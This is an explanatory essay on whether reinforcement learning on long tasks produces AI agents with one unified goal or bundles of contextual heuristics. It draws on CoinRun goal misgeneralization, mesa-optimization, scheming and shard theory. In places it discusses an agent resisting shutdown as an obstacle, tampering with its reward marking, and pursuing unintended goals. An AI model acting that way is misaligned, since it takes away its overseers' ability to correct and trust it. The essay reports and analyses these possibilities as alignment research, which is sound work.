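# Does training on long tasks produce agents with one unified goal, or larger collections of heuristics?

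## What the question is about

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the results. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. AI companies now use this method heavily to train language models on increasingly long tasks. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, disagree about what this training produces inside the agent. One possibility is a single goal that governs all its choices. Another is a large collection of learned rules, or heuristics, each active in certain situations, which together produce competent behaviour without a shared objective.

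### The CoinRun agent

The two possibilities are hard to tell apart even in a very small agent. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. In the original version, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, the coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or has used up 1,000 time steps. A version of the game is included in Procgen, a set of 16 video games that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presented as a test for learning agents. A program generates an almost unlimited number of levels at random, so memorising a few of them helps an agent little. The agent receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels and picks one of 15 actions, as *Learning Curricula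 in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes. One attempt at a level is called an episode. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an action from an image.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right end of the level. They then moved it to random reachable places. The agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend.

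An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it while heading right. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that this small gap may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The failure is easy to train away. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training and found that the agent then coped with coins placed anywhere.

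The original agent may have learned the wrong goal, reaching the end of the level, and used its skills to pursue it. Or it may have had no real goal, only a rule like "go right, and jump if something is in the way", which happened to collect the coin in training.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues narrows this down. Their network has two outputs: an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. They made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character stood at the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. Instead, the actor continued right through the wall in all 114 runs that reached it. That rules out "get to the wall" as a description of the behaviour. It also means that the two outputs had learned different substitutes for the coin, despite sharing most of their visual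 processing. This fits the second reading better, though an agent with the goal of being as far right as possible would have behaved the same way in all 114 runs.

The term "goal misgeneralization" also leaves the question open. The paper's formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. The first treats the behaviour as the pursuit of a reward function and averages over many possible reward functions. The second treats it as the output of a "device", a fixed policy that optimises nothing, and averages over many such policies. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if it is more probable under the first explanation, that is, if p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

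The researchers computed these quantities only for a toy grid, using paths they had constructed. A path to the goal's former location scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device. These are negative log probabilities, so lower is better, and the difference classifies the path as an agent's with near certainty. But the devices were likely to lose because they could observe only the type of cell in front of them, while the agents had their coordinates. Nobody ran the test on CoinRun, where "go right" would make a very short device. The paper explicitly says that it does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network has learned to run an optimisation process of its own.

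### Two senses of "horizon"

A CoinRun level is a short task, and the dispute is about long ones. The word "horizon" covers two different things here.

The first is the length of the task, meaning the number of dependent steps before success or failure is known. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expresses this length in human working time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, records how long the successful attempts take, and fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

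An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, though people often mistake it for the time the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

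A task also counts as long in this sense only if its steps depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent with one unified goal might behave differently on this kind of task from an agent that is a collection of heuristics. However, the measurements come mostly from software work, and a note from METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

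The second sense is the span of later outcomes for which the training algorithm gives an action credit or blame. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to maximise a sum of present and future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a coin 1,000 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The credit span therefore covered a whole level, even though the task was tiny by a measure like METR's.

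Developers can also do the reverse. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets γ to zero, so that only the reward for the next action counts. An overseer rates how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, and that rating is added to the reward. An agent trained this way can work through a long task even though training never credits an early step with the final outcome. Any foresight it has comes largely from the overseer.

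The credit span does not limit how far into the future the agent's goals extend, either. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes. A model with the goal "maximize gold coins over all time" might earn just as much reward in those ten minutes, in which case the reward would not penalize that goal.

Carlsmith also warns against assuming that the credit span matches what developers call an "episode". In his example, an agent can each day either take one point of reward for itself or leave ten points for the next day's agent. If a day is an episode, and training credits nothing beyond it, the agent should learn to take the point. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues that Carlsmith discusses, simple agents trained with policy gradients, a standard family of algorithms, did learn that. Some agents trained with Q-learning,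 another standard family, learned to leave the ten points almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm in principle ignores reward in later episodes. The credit span can therefore depend on details of the algorithm that a label such as "long-horizon training" mostly leaves out.

### Four properties

Arguments about whether training on long tasks produces "agents" or "goals" tend to combine several properties. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) divides agency into six traits: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Four properties matter for this question, and the example of an office temp can illustrate them all.

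Suppose the temp works at the sales desk in the mornings and in accounts in the afternoons. He knows which trains run late and how long each supplier takes to deliver. This knowledge is a world model, which lets him predict what will follow from a booking or an order. When a saleswoman has to be in Leeds by noon, he thinks of three routes, works out when each would get her there and picks the best. This is planning by lookahead, or goal-directed search, which means generating options, predicting their consequences and comparing them against a target. When the rail company cancels the train, he tries for a seat on a coach, finds none, and rings round for a hire car. He is showing persistence, which means returning to the same target after obstacles and surprises.

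He has these three properties but may still lack the fourth, a unified objective. At the sales desk he will spend £60 to save someone an hour. In accounts, after lunch, he refuses to spend £10 for the same saving, because his job there is to keep costs down. He pursues a different target at each desk and has learned no way to weigh one against the other. With a unified objective, he would trade money against time at the same rate all day, unless an hour really was worth less in the afternoon.

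The claim that an agent has a unified objective is informative only if the objective can be used to predict what the agent will do in situations nobody has yet listed, such as the temp's first day at a third desk. One could still say that the temp has a single objective, to do whatever his current desk requires, but that description is so loose that it would fit any behaviour.

Persistence causes the most confusion, because it describes an agent's behaviour without specifying the mechanism behind it. Nate Soares makes it central to his essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. In his behaviourist sense, an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry,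 loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares explicitly makes no claim about internal states. By this standard the CoinRun agent is modestly persistent, since it keeps heading right past the obstacles in each level, but a fixed rule could explain all of that behaviour. Another agent from the same study was trained to find cheese in mazes, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that it pursues "multiple context-dependent goals".

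### What training selects for

The argument for expecting a unified goal is based on selection. Training keeps whatever earns reward, and reward depends on what the agent does, not on how it is organised internally. A collection of heuristics would therefore earn as much reward as a single goal if it produced the same behaviour. The question is which internal organisation earns more reward as tasks become longer and less familiar.

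*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) contains an early version of this comparison. Training can work out most of an agent's behavior in advance and leave behind "a network of highly-tuned heuristics", which takes little compute to run. Those heuristics, however, have to work in every situation the agent later meets, while an agent that searches as it acts only has to find a good action for its current situation. In the paper's chess example, a network trained to play well, with no search programmed in, would plausibly have to learn something like a search through possible moves. That would be evidence of lookahead, but the target of the search could still change from one task to the next.

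Besides reward, the outcome depends on which policies training finds, and some are easier to find than others; "go right" was apparently easier than "go to the coin". It also depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, meaning how far short of the best possible reward an agent can fall before training corrects it. With a lot of slack, a slightly worse collection of heuristics could survive indefinitely. And where two organisations earn exactly the same reward, as the two readings of the CoinRun agent did on its training levels, reward cannot determine which one training produces.

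Researchers can agree on all of this and still expect different results. Soares and others think an agent can succeed at long tasks in a surprising world only if it keeps steering back to some stable target, and that such an agent will come to search for ways to reach it. Shard theory pictures a trained agent as a set of "shards", which are influences on its decisions that past reward strengthened and that particular contexts activate. Its proponents think shards can keep scaling to longer tasks without merging into one objective. A third group thinks an agent can get better at planning without needing a lasting goal of its own, because the target can come from outside each time, through a prompt or through the scaffold (the software around a language model that stores its notes, calls its tools and prompts it to continue).

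## The case that long tasks favour a unified goal

### Returning to the target after each obstacle

Nate Soares wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in November 2023 to answer people who thought language models had disproved predictions that AI would be goal-driven. Models at the time did not seem to want very much, and they also did badly at long tasks, such as a new kind of large engineering project or a series of novels full of foreshadowing. Soares claims these are more or less the same fact, so he expects AI to behave more as if it wants things as it gets better at long tasks.

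Soares's argument starts from what goes wrong in long tasks. Suppose an agent has to move a hospital's records to new software and meets obstacles that nobody listed beforehand: the old database stores dates in two formats, the supplier withdraws a tool the agent was relying on, and the nurses refuse to use the new screens. After each one, the agent has to work out what has changed, find a way round it and aim at the same outcome again. An agent that switched to a new target at every obstacle would seldom finish what it began. So the agents that reliably finish long tasks are the ones that keep returning to their target, and that is all Soares means when he says that an agent "wants" something.

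The last step is true by definition, and Soares calls the connection almost tautological. The argument therefore depends on the step before it, that agents are unlikely to succeed at long tasks in any other way. Soares also treats wanting as a matter of degree, so a chess program that wins however its opponent moves already behaves a little as if it wanted checkmate.

Soares says he makes no claim about the agent's internal states, but at one point he does make one. If an agent makes long plans and sticks to them through many obstacles, he finds it hard to imagine that it doesn't "contain some reasonably strong optimization". The argument from behaviour doesn't establish this.

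Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky later restated the argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they keep Soares's behavioural definition of wanting but don't claim to know which tasks require it. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they write that they think a cure for ageing would need a dogged, strategic AI, but they are unsure whether a cure for cancer would. Without a threshold for when a task requires wanting, it is difficult to say which success by an AI that doesn't want things would count against their argument.

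### Why the whole plan cannot be written in advance

One way to avoid building a persistent agent would be to have an AI write a complete plan for people to follow. Soares argues that this fails because the plan would be too big.

Suppose a biologist has to run 20 experiments in a row, each with three possible results, and the right next experiment depends on all the results so far. A complete plan written in advance would have 3²⁰ possible endings, or about 3.5 billion, and would need instructions for about 1.7 billion situations. A biologist who decides as the results come in makes only 20 decisions. In this sense a reasoner compresses the plan, because "run the experiment, think about the result and choose the next one" replaces all those instructions. Soares adds that a surprising result may force the biologist to rethink her concepts. A complete plan would have to include that rethinking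 for every possible result, including those that never occur.

In *dxu's shortform*, the commenter dxu argues that as tasks get longer, the possible routes to success multiply and get more complicated. It then becomes hard to describe those routes usefully in any simpler way than by the outcome they should reach. An agent that can turn a description of that outcome into actions has a great advantage, though dxu allows that this needn't amount to a "goal" in the ordinary sense.

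The figure of 1.7 billion counts a separate instruction for every history of results. If the right experiment depended only on how often each result had come up, the biologist would need 1,540 instructions. If it depended only on the latest result, four would be enough, including one for the first experiment. The size of the tree rules out a table that lists every case, but compact rules could still work if the task has enough regularity.

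Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, argue that the hardest tasks don't have enough. Their examples are projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. People can describe the outcome they want from such a project but not the steps that lead there, and the obstacles are varied and unlike earlier ones. An AI can't have memorised a strategy for each, so it has to work out strategies as it goes and recognise which of them lead to success. The standard it uses concerns the future state of the world. Once you know that state, learning which actions led to it tells you nothing more about whether the AI succeeded:

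P(success | future state, actions) = P(success | future state)

Gillen and Barnett call such an AI approximately consequentialist. It could also obey constraints on its actions, like a person who refuses to kill or flinches from heights. They distinguish a goal, which is a representation inside the AI, from an outcome in the world. But their argument depends on the AI being able to pursue an outcome when a task requires it, which leaves open whether it pursues the same outcome in its next task.

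### What error correction is worth

Training on long tasks would reward persistence, because more steps give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs none of its errors, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and its success rate rises to about 90%.

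| Steps in the task | No repair | Repairs 9 errors in 10 | Repairs 99 errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, and any unrepaired error fails the task. Repairing nine errors in ten would raise its success rate by only about nine percentage points on a ten-step task, and by more than 50 points on a 100-step task. Many errors in real tasks do no lasting harm, but the reward for repairing errors should still grow with task length.

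However, the table is the same whatever mechanism makes the repairs. A programming agent could learn one rule to undo an edit if a test fails after it, and another to retry a download that times out. Neither rule requires the agent to predict anything or compare plans. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature all day with an even simpler mechanism. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *The Road to Wanting*, it cannot predict consequences or search through possible actions, and it does not react with surprise if its thermometer sticks at 67°F.

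So if learned rules can repair nine errors in ten, the agent can reach 90% success on a 100-step task without any search. Search would help with the remaining errors, which no rule fits. If it repairs nine in ten of those, success on the 100-step task rises from 90% to 99%, a gain that training might reward only weakly, but success on the 1,000-step task rises from 37% to 90%. This is the best support for Soares's view, because it gives a reason why longer tasks would favour a general ability to handle surprises over a longer list of rules. The argument is limited, though, because training can also add rules for rare errors if the agent meets each kind often enough to learn one.

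### Why the target may not be the one developers trained for

Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that an agent that succeeds at long tasks has to pursue some target, but not necessarily the target of its training. He uses human evolution as an example. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them, and in their surroundings those wants led them to have many descendants. Aliens watching them might have concluded that humans were trying to spread their genes. Humans later invented birth control, which showed that spreading their genes had never been their goal.

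*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) offers a reason why evolution produced so many separate wants. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. Selection can reduce the reasoning an agent has to do by giving it wants that usually lead to the right result.

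The example therefore supports Soares's claim that an agent can end up with the wrong goals, but it is evidence against a unified goal. Humans carry out projects that last decades even though they want many different things and often trade them off inconsistently. Soares himself expects an AI to end up with "a tangled web of correlates" of what its developers intended. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, likewise describes the worry in Yudkowsky and Soares's book as being about a complex tangle of strange drives.

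Soares thinks such an agent would be dangerous because it would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. In a critical review posted under the essay, Steven Byrnes replies that an AI could want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity. If the desire for integrity were strong enough, the AI would act on it when the two conflicted.

### When training might produce search

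Hubinger and colleagues go further than Soares and consider the agent's internal structure. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). An agent could therefore want something in Soares's sense without being an optimiser in Hubinger's.

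The paper's main condition for learned search is a varied environment, and it gives a toy model. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total, and the agent may meet N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The agent can supply x bits of its own by searching as it acts, but training has to spend f(x) bits to build a search that strong. Whatever is left goes into tuning heuristics, and the N situations have to share it. The best amount of search is

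x* = argmaxₓ [(P − f(x)) / N + x], where f(x) ≤ P.

As an illustration, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x². With 10 situations, the best policy uses half a bit of search, and heuristics supply another 99.75 bits in each situation. With 100 situations, it uses 5 bits of search, and heuristics supply another 7.5 bits in each. Greater variety keeps shifting training from heuristics to search until, from 200 situations upwards, all of it goes into search.

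The formula contains no term for task length, so length matters only if longer tasks put the agent in more situations that need different handling. N is also hard to count, according to the paper. A single rule may have been enough for nearly all of the CoinRun agent's training levels, in which case N was tiny. If most long tasks consist of familiar steps in new combinations, heuristics could handle much of that work too.

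Another condition is a bias towards simple policies. A list of every turn through one long maze takes more space than a short program that can solve any maze. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore find the general program even if the agent only sees one maze. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes this. It argues that search uses computation and memory that could go towards a better policy, and that ordinary training doesn't favour short descriptions strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics.

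Training also has to reach a search algorithm through small improvements, which is difficult if a partly built one is useless. Memory should help, because it lets an agent store intermediate results and spread a long computation over many steps. Practice at predicting people might also help, because people plan, and an agent that can model their planning could reuse the same machinery to make its own plans.

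Even if all these conditions hold, they favour search, not any one objective. The paper assumes in a footnote that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. It calls this assumption reasonable but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

### How separate values might merge

In *Value Formation* (2022), Thane Ruthenis tries to supply the missing step. His agent starts with a world model and many heuristics, each of which uses part of that model to recommend actions. Together the heuristics get a good share of the reward, but the environment is too complicated for them to get all of it, so training also builds a general-purpose search.

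Ruthenis thinks training can't point this search straight at the reward, because training makes only small changes that help immediately. Handing control to a new search would bypass the heuristics and lose the knowledge of what works that training had built into them. Instead, the heuristics begin to direct the search. For instance, a heuristic that reacts to danger can set it the problem of finding an escape.

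The agent then uses its search to study the heuristics. It observes when each one becomes active, tries them out on imagined situations and works out what each tends to achieve. It then looks for broader goals that would explain several of these contextual goals at once. Ruthenis calls this value compilation. He gives the example of a vain man who grew up rich and liked expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, the man decides that he really values status. This broader goal replaces the earlier ones, so he will happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

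Ruthenis gives four reasons why this merging should continue. An agent steered by different heuristics at different moments will work against itself, and others can exploit its inconsistent choices. Checking a long list of contextual goals before every action is slow. Training may directly reward looking for a way to combine the goals, since only the combination tracks the reward well. And a broad goal still applies in unfamiliar surroundings, where narrow ones may not.

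Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a similar process and compares it to a scientific theory absorbing older ideas, as when Euclidean geometry became a special case of a more general geometry. The comparison is helpful, but a scientist who merges two ideas wrongly can discover the mistake through observation. Ruthenis accepts that several final goals may fit the same set of heuristics, and the agent, unlike the scientist, may have no further evidence to choose between them.

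He also describes cases where goals stop merging. A taste in fruit and a view on the Oxford comma may never affect the same decision, so the agent keeps both. Other goals conflict, and the agent has to weigh them. Some heuristics may block the process, as when a person refuses to give up a moral rule for the sake of consistency. The order of events also matters. Someone who reads about spiders for years before living among them may decide that he likes spiders from a distance, while someone who met them from the start may only find them "kind of neat". The result could be a single goal or a shorter list of goals.

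Ruthenis's account is detailed, but he presents it as a model and reports no experiment. In his account, most of the merging happens through the agent's own reasoning while it runs, rather than through training. He expects the agent to become superintelligent long before training could write a single final goal into its parameters. An agent with many contextual goals today would therefore fit his account as an early stage. Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, replied that he saw no reason why heuristics should lose control to the search.

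### From one task to many

The plan tree and the error-correction figures both concern a single task. They give good reason to expect that an agent will keep returning to that task's target, but a unified objective must also persist across tasks. An agent with a unified objective would be pursuing the same thing when it moves hospital records on Monday and designs an advertising campaign on Tuesday. An agent could repair 99 errors in 100 on both days without carrying Monday's target over to Tuesday. Paul Christiano makes a related objection, that a prompt can supply the target each time. There is also a theorem that success at many long tasks requires a world model, but it doesn't establish what the agent will use that model for.

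Ruthenis's point about inconsistent choices is the most promising way to close this gap, and the example of the office temp shows when it works. If he had turned down the £60 expense in the morning and approved the £10 one in the afternoon, the firm would have saved the same hour for £50 less. An owner who judged him on the whole day's results would have a reason to correct him. But if the sales manager judged him only on speed and the accounts manager only on cost, both would be satisfied, whereas a temp who valued an hour at the same rate all day would disappoint at least one of them.

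The same applies to reinforcement learning, which penalises an inconsistent trade-off only if some reward depends on both choices. Developers who train an agent on many separate tasks, each with its own instructions and score, reward it for changing targets when the instructions change.

A preference for simple policies might well lead an agent to use one search procedure for every task, because search is complicated and works in much the same way everywhere. It gives less reason to expect a single goal, because a goal can be short by comparison, and the agent hardly has to store one that arrives in the prompt.

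A unified objective could still arise if pursuing one target raised the agent's reward in every training task. One candidate is getting a high score from whatever is marking the work. This can be tested, because an agent with that goal would tamper with the marking in any task where it expected to get away with it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that advanced AI could learn goals of its own that generalise beyond its training, though they too speak of goals in the plural.

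Longer tasks could also combine what used to be separate tasks. An agent that runs a company for a year has to deal with sales, accounts and hiring, and a single profit figure may cover them all. If training uses that figure to reward every decision, inconsistent trade-offs between money and time will reduce the agent's reward, so it will have to learn a common measure, or enough rules to imitate one. A method such as MONA rates each action as it happens, so keeping those trade-offs consistent becomes largely the overseer's job. Even a year-long score covers only that company, so it gives the agent no reason to keep pursuing the same target in its next job.

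## The case that contextual heuristics keep scaling

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, starts from what a single reward changes inside an agent, whereas the arguments for a unified goal start from which kind of agent would earn the most reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the institute where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, uses friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. This creates a shard that influences the person's decisions, mostly in situations like the ones in which it formed.

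Pope and Turner wrote about people, but researchers also apply the theory to AI. In *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, David Udell says it aims to explain how the reward schedules of trained models and humans relate to the values they end up with. When Daniel Filan interviewed Pope on AXRP in 2023, he described the theory as focusing on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's detailed wiring starts out random, that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will experience next, and that rewards strengthen the thoughts that led to them. A language model's training is roughly similar. Its parameters start out random, it learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it.

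### From reflexes to bids

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to like apple juice. They admit the details are speculative. They suppose the baby's genes supply a simple circuit that gives a reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar.

At first, the baby happens to pick up a pouch of juice and sip it. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the sip, and after some repetition she reflexively moves her arm towards any juice pouch in the middle of her view. She can't yet respond to a pouch behind her, because her brain doesn't represent it.

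Meanwhile, she is learning to predict what she will see and feel, which gradually gives her a world model that can represent a pouch that is out of sight. One day she happens to turn round and sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex and leads to a reward. The reward strengthens both the reflex and the tendency to turn round when her world model represents juice behind her.

Later rules use her predictions, which is already a crude form of planning. For example, she makes a movement if she predicts that it will bring the pouch into view.

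By this time, other rewards have created other shards, including one that draws the baby towards friendly adults. If she keeps turning back and forth between the juice and an adult, she gets neither, so learning should weaken this dithering. She needs some process that settles on one plan. Pope and Turner describe this process as "bidding", in which the juice shard makes her more likely to choose plans that she predicts will end with her drinking juice. Bidding is a metaphor. Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is, and they don't think of shards as small people with their own world models.

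In this account, the baby comes to want juice, even though the taste of sugar triggered the reward. The reward strengthened the computations that led to it, which were about the pouch. It didn't strengthen a computation like "do whatever will activate my reward circuit", because no such computation had played a part. If she grew up and someone offered to stimulate the circuit with a wire in her brain, she would predict that she'd drink less juice afterwards, and her juice shard would count against the plan.

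### Planning without a fixed objective

The baby ends up choosing actions by their predicted consequences. Shard theory's proponents therefore accept that agents plan, but they deny that planning requires searching for whatever scores best on the same single objective in every situation. Turner says an agent's values are more like a contextual yardstick for making trade-offs than a target it pursues everywhere.

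Shard theory has no agreed formula, but a simple one makes the distinction clearer. Suppose an agent chooses the plan with the highest score, where

score = w₁(context) × b₁(outcome) + w₂(context) × b₂(outcome) + …

Here "outcome" is what the agent predicts the plan will lead to, bᵢ is how strongly shard i favours that outcome, and wᵢ is how active the shard is in the current context. If the weights are constant, the agent has a unified objective, even if it has a hundred shards and the objective is complicated. An agent with only two shards can lack a unified objective if its weights change with the context. The office temp is an example because he trades money against time at a different rate at each desk but plans equally well at both.

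Pope and Turner think people's weights change in this way. A shopper might avoid the supermarket's sweets aisle so as not to be tempted. This makes sense if seeing sweets activates a shard that otherwise has little influence. The shopper can predict this, and his other shards lead him to choose another aisle. Someone with a fixed exchange rate between sweets, health and leisure would have little reason to avoid the aisle, since he could walk down it and either buy the sweets or not.

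Turner also thinks this kind of agent is less likely to pursue its values to absurd extremes. A planner that searched millions of plans for the highest score on some measure of "candy" might find a plan that exploits a flaw in the measure. A candy shard influences which plans the agent thinks of and develops, so it doesn't have to give sensible scores to every possible plan. Thane Ruthenis, whose account of merging values Turner was disputing, replied that a very capable agent could find an extremely good plan with trivial effort. Even if it took the first plan that seemed good enough, that plan might be close to the best possible one.

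### How heuristics could handle longer tasks

A heuristic can be much more general than a reflex, and a list of reflexes would soon fail at the kind of long project Nate Soares has in mind. The baby's first rule for getting juice applied only to a pouch in the middle of her view, but later rules applied wherever her world model placed the juice. Turner expects shards such as "go home" and "make people happy" to carry over well to new environments. A programming agent's rule for undoing a bad edit could also apply to databases, websites and spreadsheets it had never seen before.

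Heuristics can also share computations. Turner thinks a preference for simple networks should discourage an agent from learning five separate ways to work out whether it can reach the other side of a room, since it would be simpler for all five heuristics to use the same calculation. If many heuristics need to predict consequences and compare plans, they could likewise share one planner. Each new heuristic would then only have to supply a target or a preference, because the agent would already have learned how to plan.

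An agent can also do more with the heuristics it has by combining them in new ways. An agent with 50 skills can arrange them in 6.25 million sequences of four, if it can repeat skills. Most of those sequences are useless, so the agent needs some way to choose among them, but it doesn't need to learn each one separately. Reinforcement learning researchers have long studied a similar setup, in which a higher-level controller switches learned sub-policies, called "options", on and off.

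Training can also give credit to early steps in a long chain without teaching the agent to search. One common method, temporal-difference learning, keeps an estimate V(s) of the reward still to come from each state s. After every step, it updates the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state, r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor and α controls the size of the update. Turning round becomes valuable because it leads to a state in which grabbing the juice is already valuable. In the simplest version, with a single reward at the end, credit moves back one step per attempt, so it needs 1,000 attempts to reach the start of a 1,000-step task. Practical methods spread credit faster. Some researchers with a background in this kind of learning think shards are the parts of a network that jointly approximate V. Turner disagrees with a similar reading,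 in which shards predict reward. He thinks past rewards shaped the shards, but most shards don't predict reward.

These mechanisms work best when a long task consists of familiar parts, but Soares's hardest cases include unfamiliar ones. If a supplier withdraws a tool halfway through a project and no learned rule fits, a simple reflex won't find a replacement, so the shared planner has to. As tasks become less familiar, the agent depends more on its planner and looks less like a bundle of reflexes. It can still lack a unified objective, because different shards may direct the planner toward different goals in different contexts. On this version of shard theory, both sides expect very capable agents to plan, but disagree about whether the agents' goals will merge.

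### Whether the shards would merge

Shard theory itself gives a reason to expect some merging. Its proponents expect shards that can plan ahead and apply in many contexts to gain influence over the others. For example, a shard for staying healthy might steer someone away from a sweet shop. The sweets shard then doesn't activate, so it gets no further reward, while the health shard stays useful elsewhere and grows stronger.

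A toy model shows how far this could go. Give each shard a strength, and suppose the agent follows the health shard, whose strength is h, rather than the sweets shard, whose strength is s, with probability

p = eʰ / (eʰ + eˢ)

If both strengths, h and s, are zero, the agent follows each shard half the time. If s stays at zero, the agent follows the health shard 95% of the time when h is 3 and over 99% of the time when h is 5.

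However, the model gives each shard the same strength in every situation, which is hard to reconcile with the theory's claim that shards depend on context. Someone who always avoids sweet shops gets no practice at resisting sweets inside one. If he enters one by accident, the old shard might be as strong as before. Training could remove an unused shard in other ways, such as by penalising large parameters, but avoidance alone might leave it intact.

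An agent could also resolve conflicts between its shards through something like bargaining. If its health and sweets shards kept interfering with each other's plans, it might settle on a rule such as eating sweets only on Saturdays. This rule would make its behaviour more consistent without necessarily fixing how it trades off health against sweets in other decisions, so the agent could still lack a unified goal.

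Ruthenis expects reflection to take the agent further. In his discussion with Turner, he imagines a shard that alarms someone when she hears crunching sounds at night while camping in an unfamiliar forest. The shard does nothing while she plans the trip at home, but if she notices what the alarm is for, she can choose a campsite away from a noisy waterfall or teach her child to listen for predators. Avoiding an ambush is a more useful goal than reacting to crunching sounds, and avoiding death is more useful still, because each applies in more situations than the last. Ruthenis thinks a capable agent would keep generalizing in this way until it had combined everything into one global goal, though possibly one with many terms.

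Turner doubts that heuristics would "lose control" to the planner. He thinks planning probably develops because heuristics make use of it, in which case they direct it from the start and never have to hand over control. He also asked why the planner should be in charge of studying the shards, when broad shards could direct it to do so, and why a shard that cares about people would ever support a plan in which people die. On his view, an agent's existing values guide its reflection, like its other activities, so they can block a revision they oppose.

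Ruthenis conceded part of this. He came to think that shards don't tend to merge on their own, but that training pushes sufficiently advanced agents into merging them anyway. He argued that an agent aiming directly at reward could work out whatever heuristics it needed in each new environment, so once it had time to adapt, it would do at least as well as any fixed collection of shards. Turner objects to this kind of reasoning because it describes an agent that would score well but doesn't show how training could produce it. He compares it to arguing that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because an armed wolf would have an enormous advantage.

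The camper example is a good argument for turning a reflex into an explicit goal, because she has to plan before the reflex can help her, but it is a weaker argument for a single goal. She gains a lot by understanding that her alarm protects her from predators, but much less by working out how much of that safety she would give up for her friends' happiness, unless she often has to choose between them.

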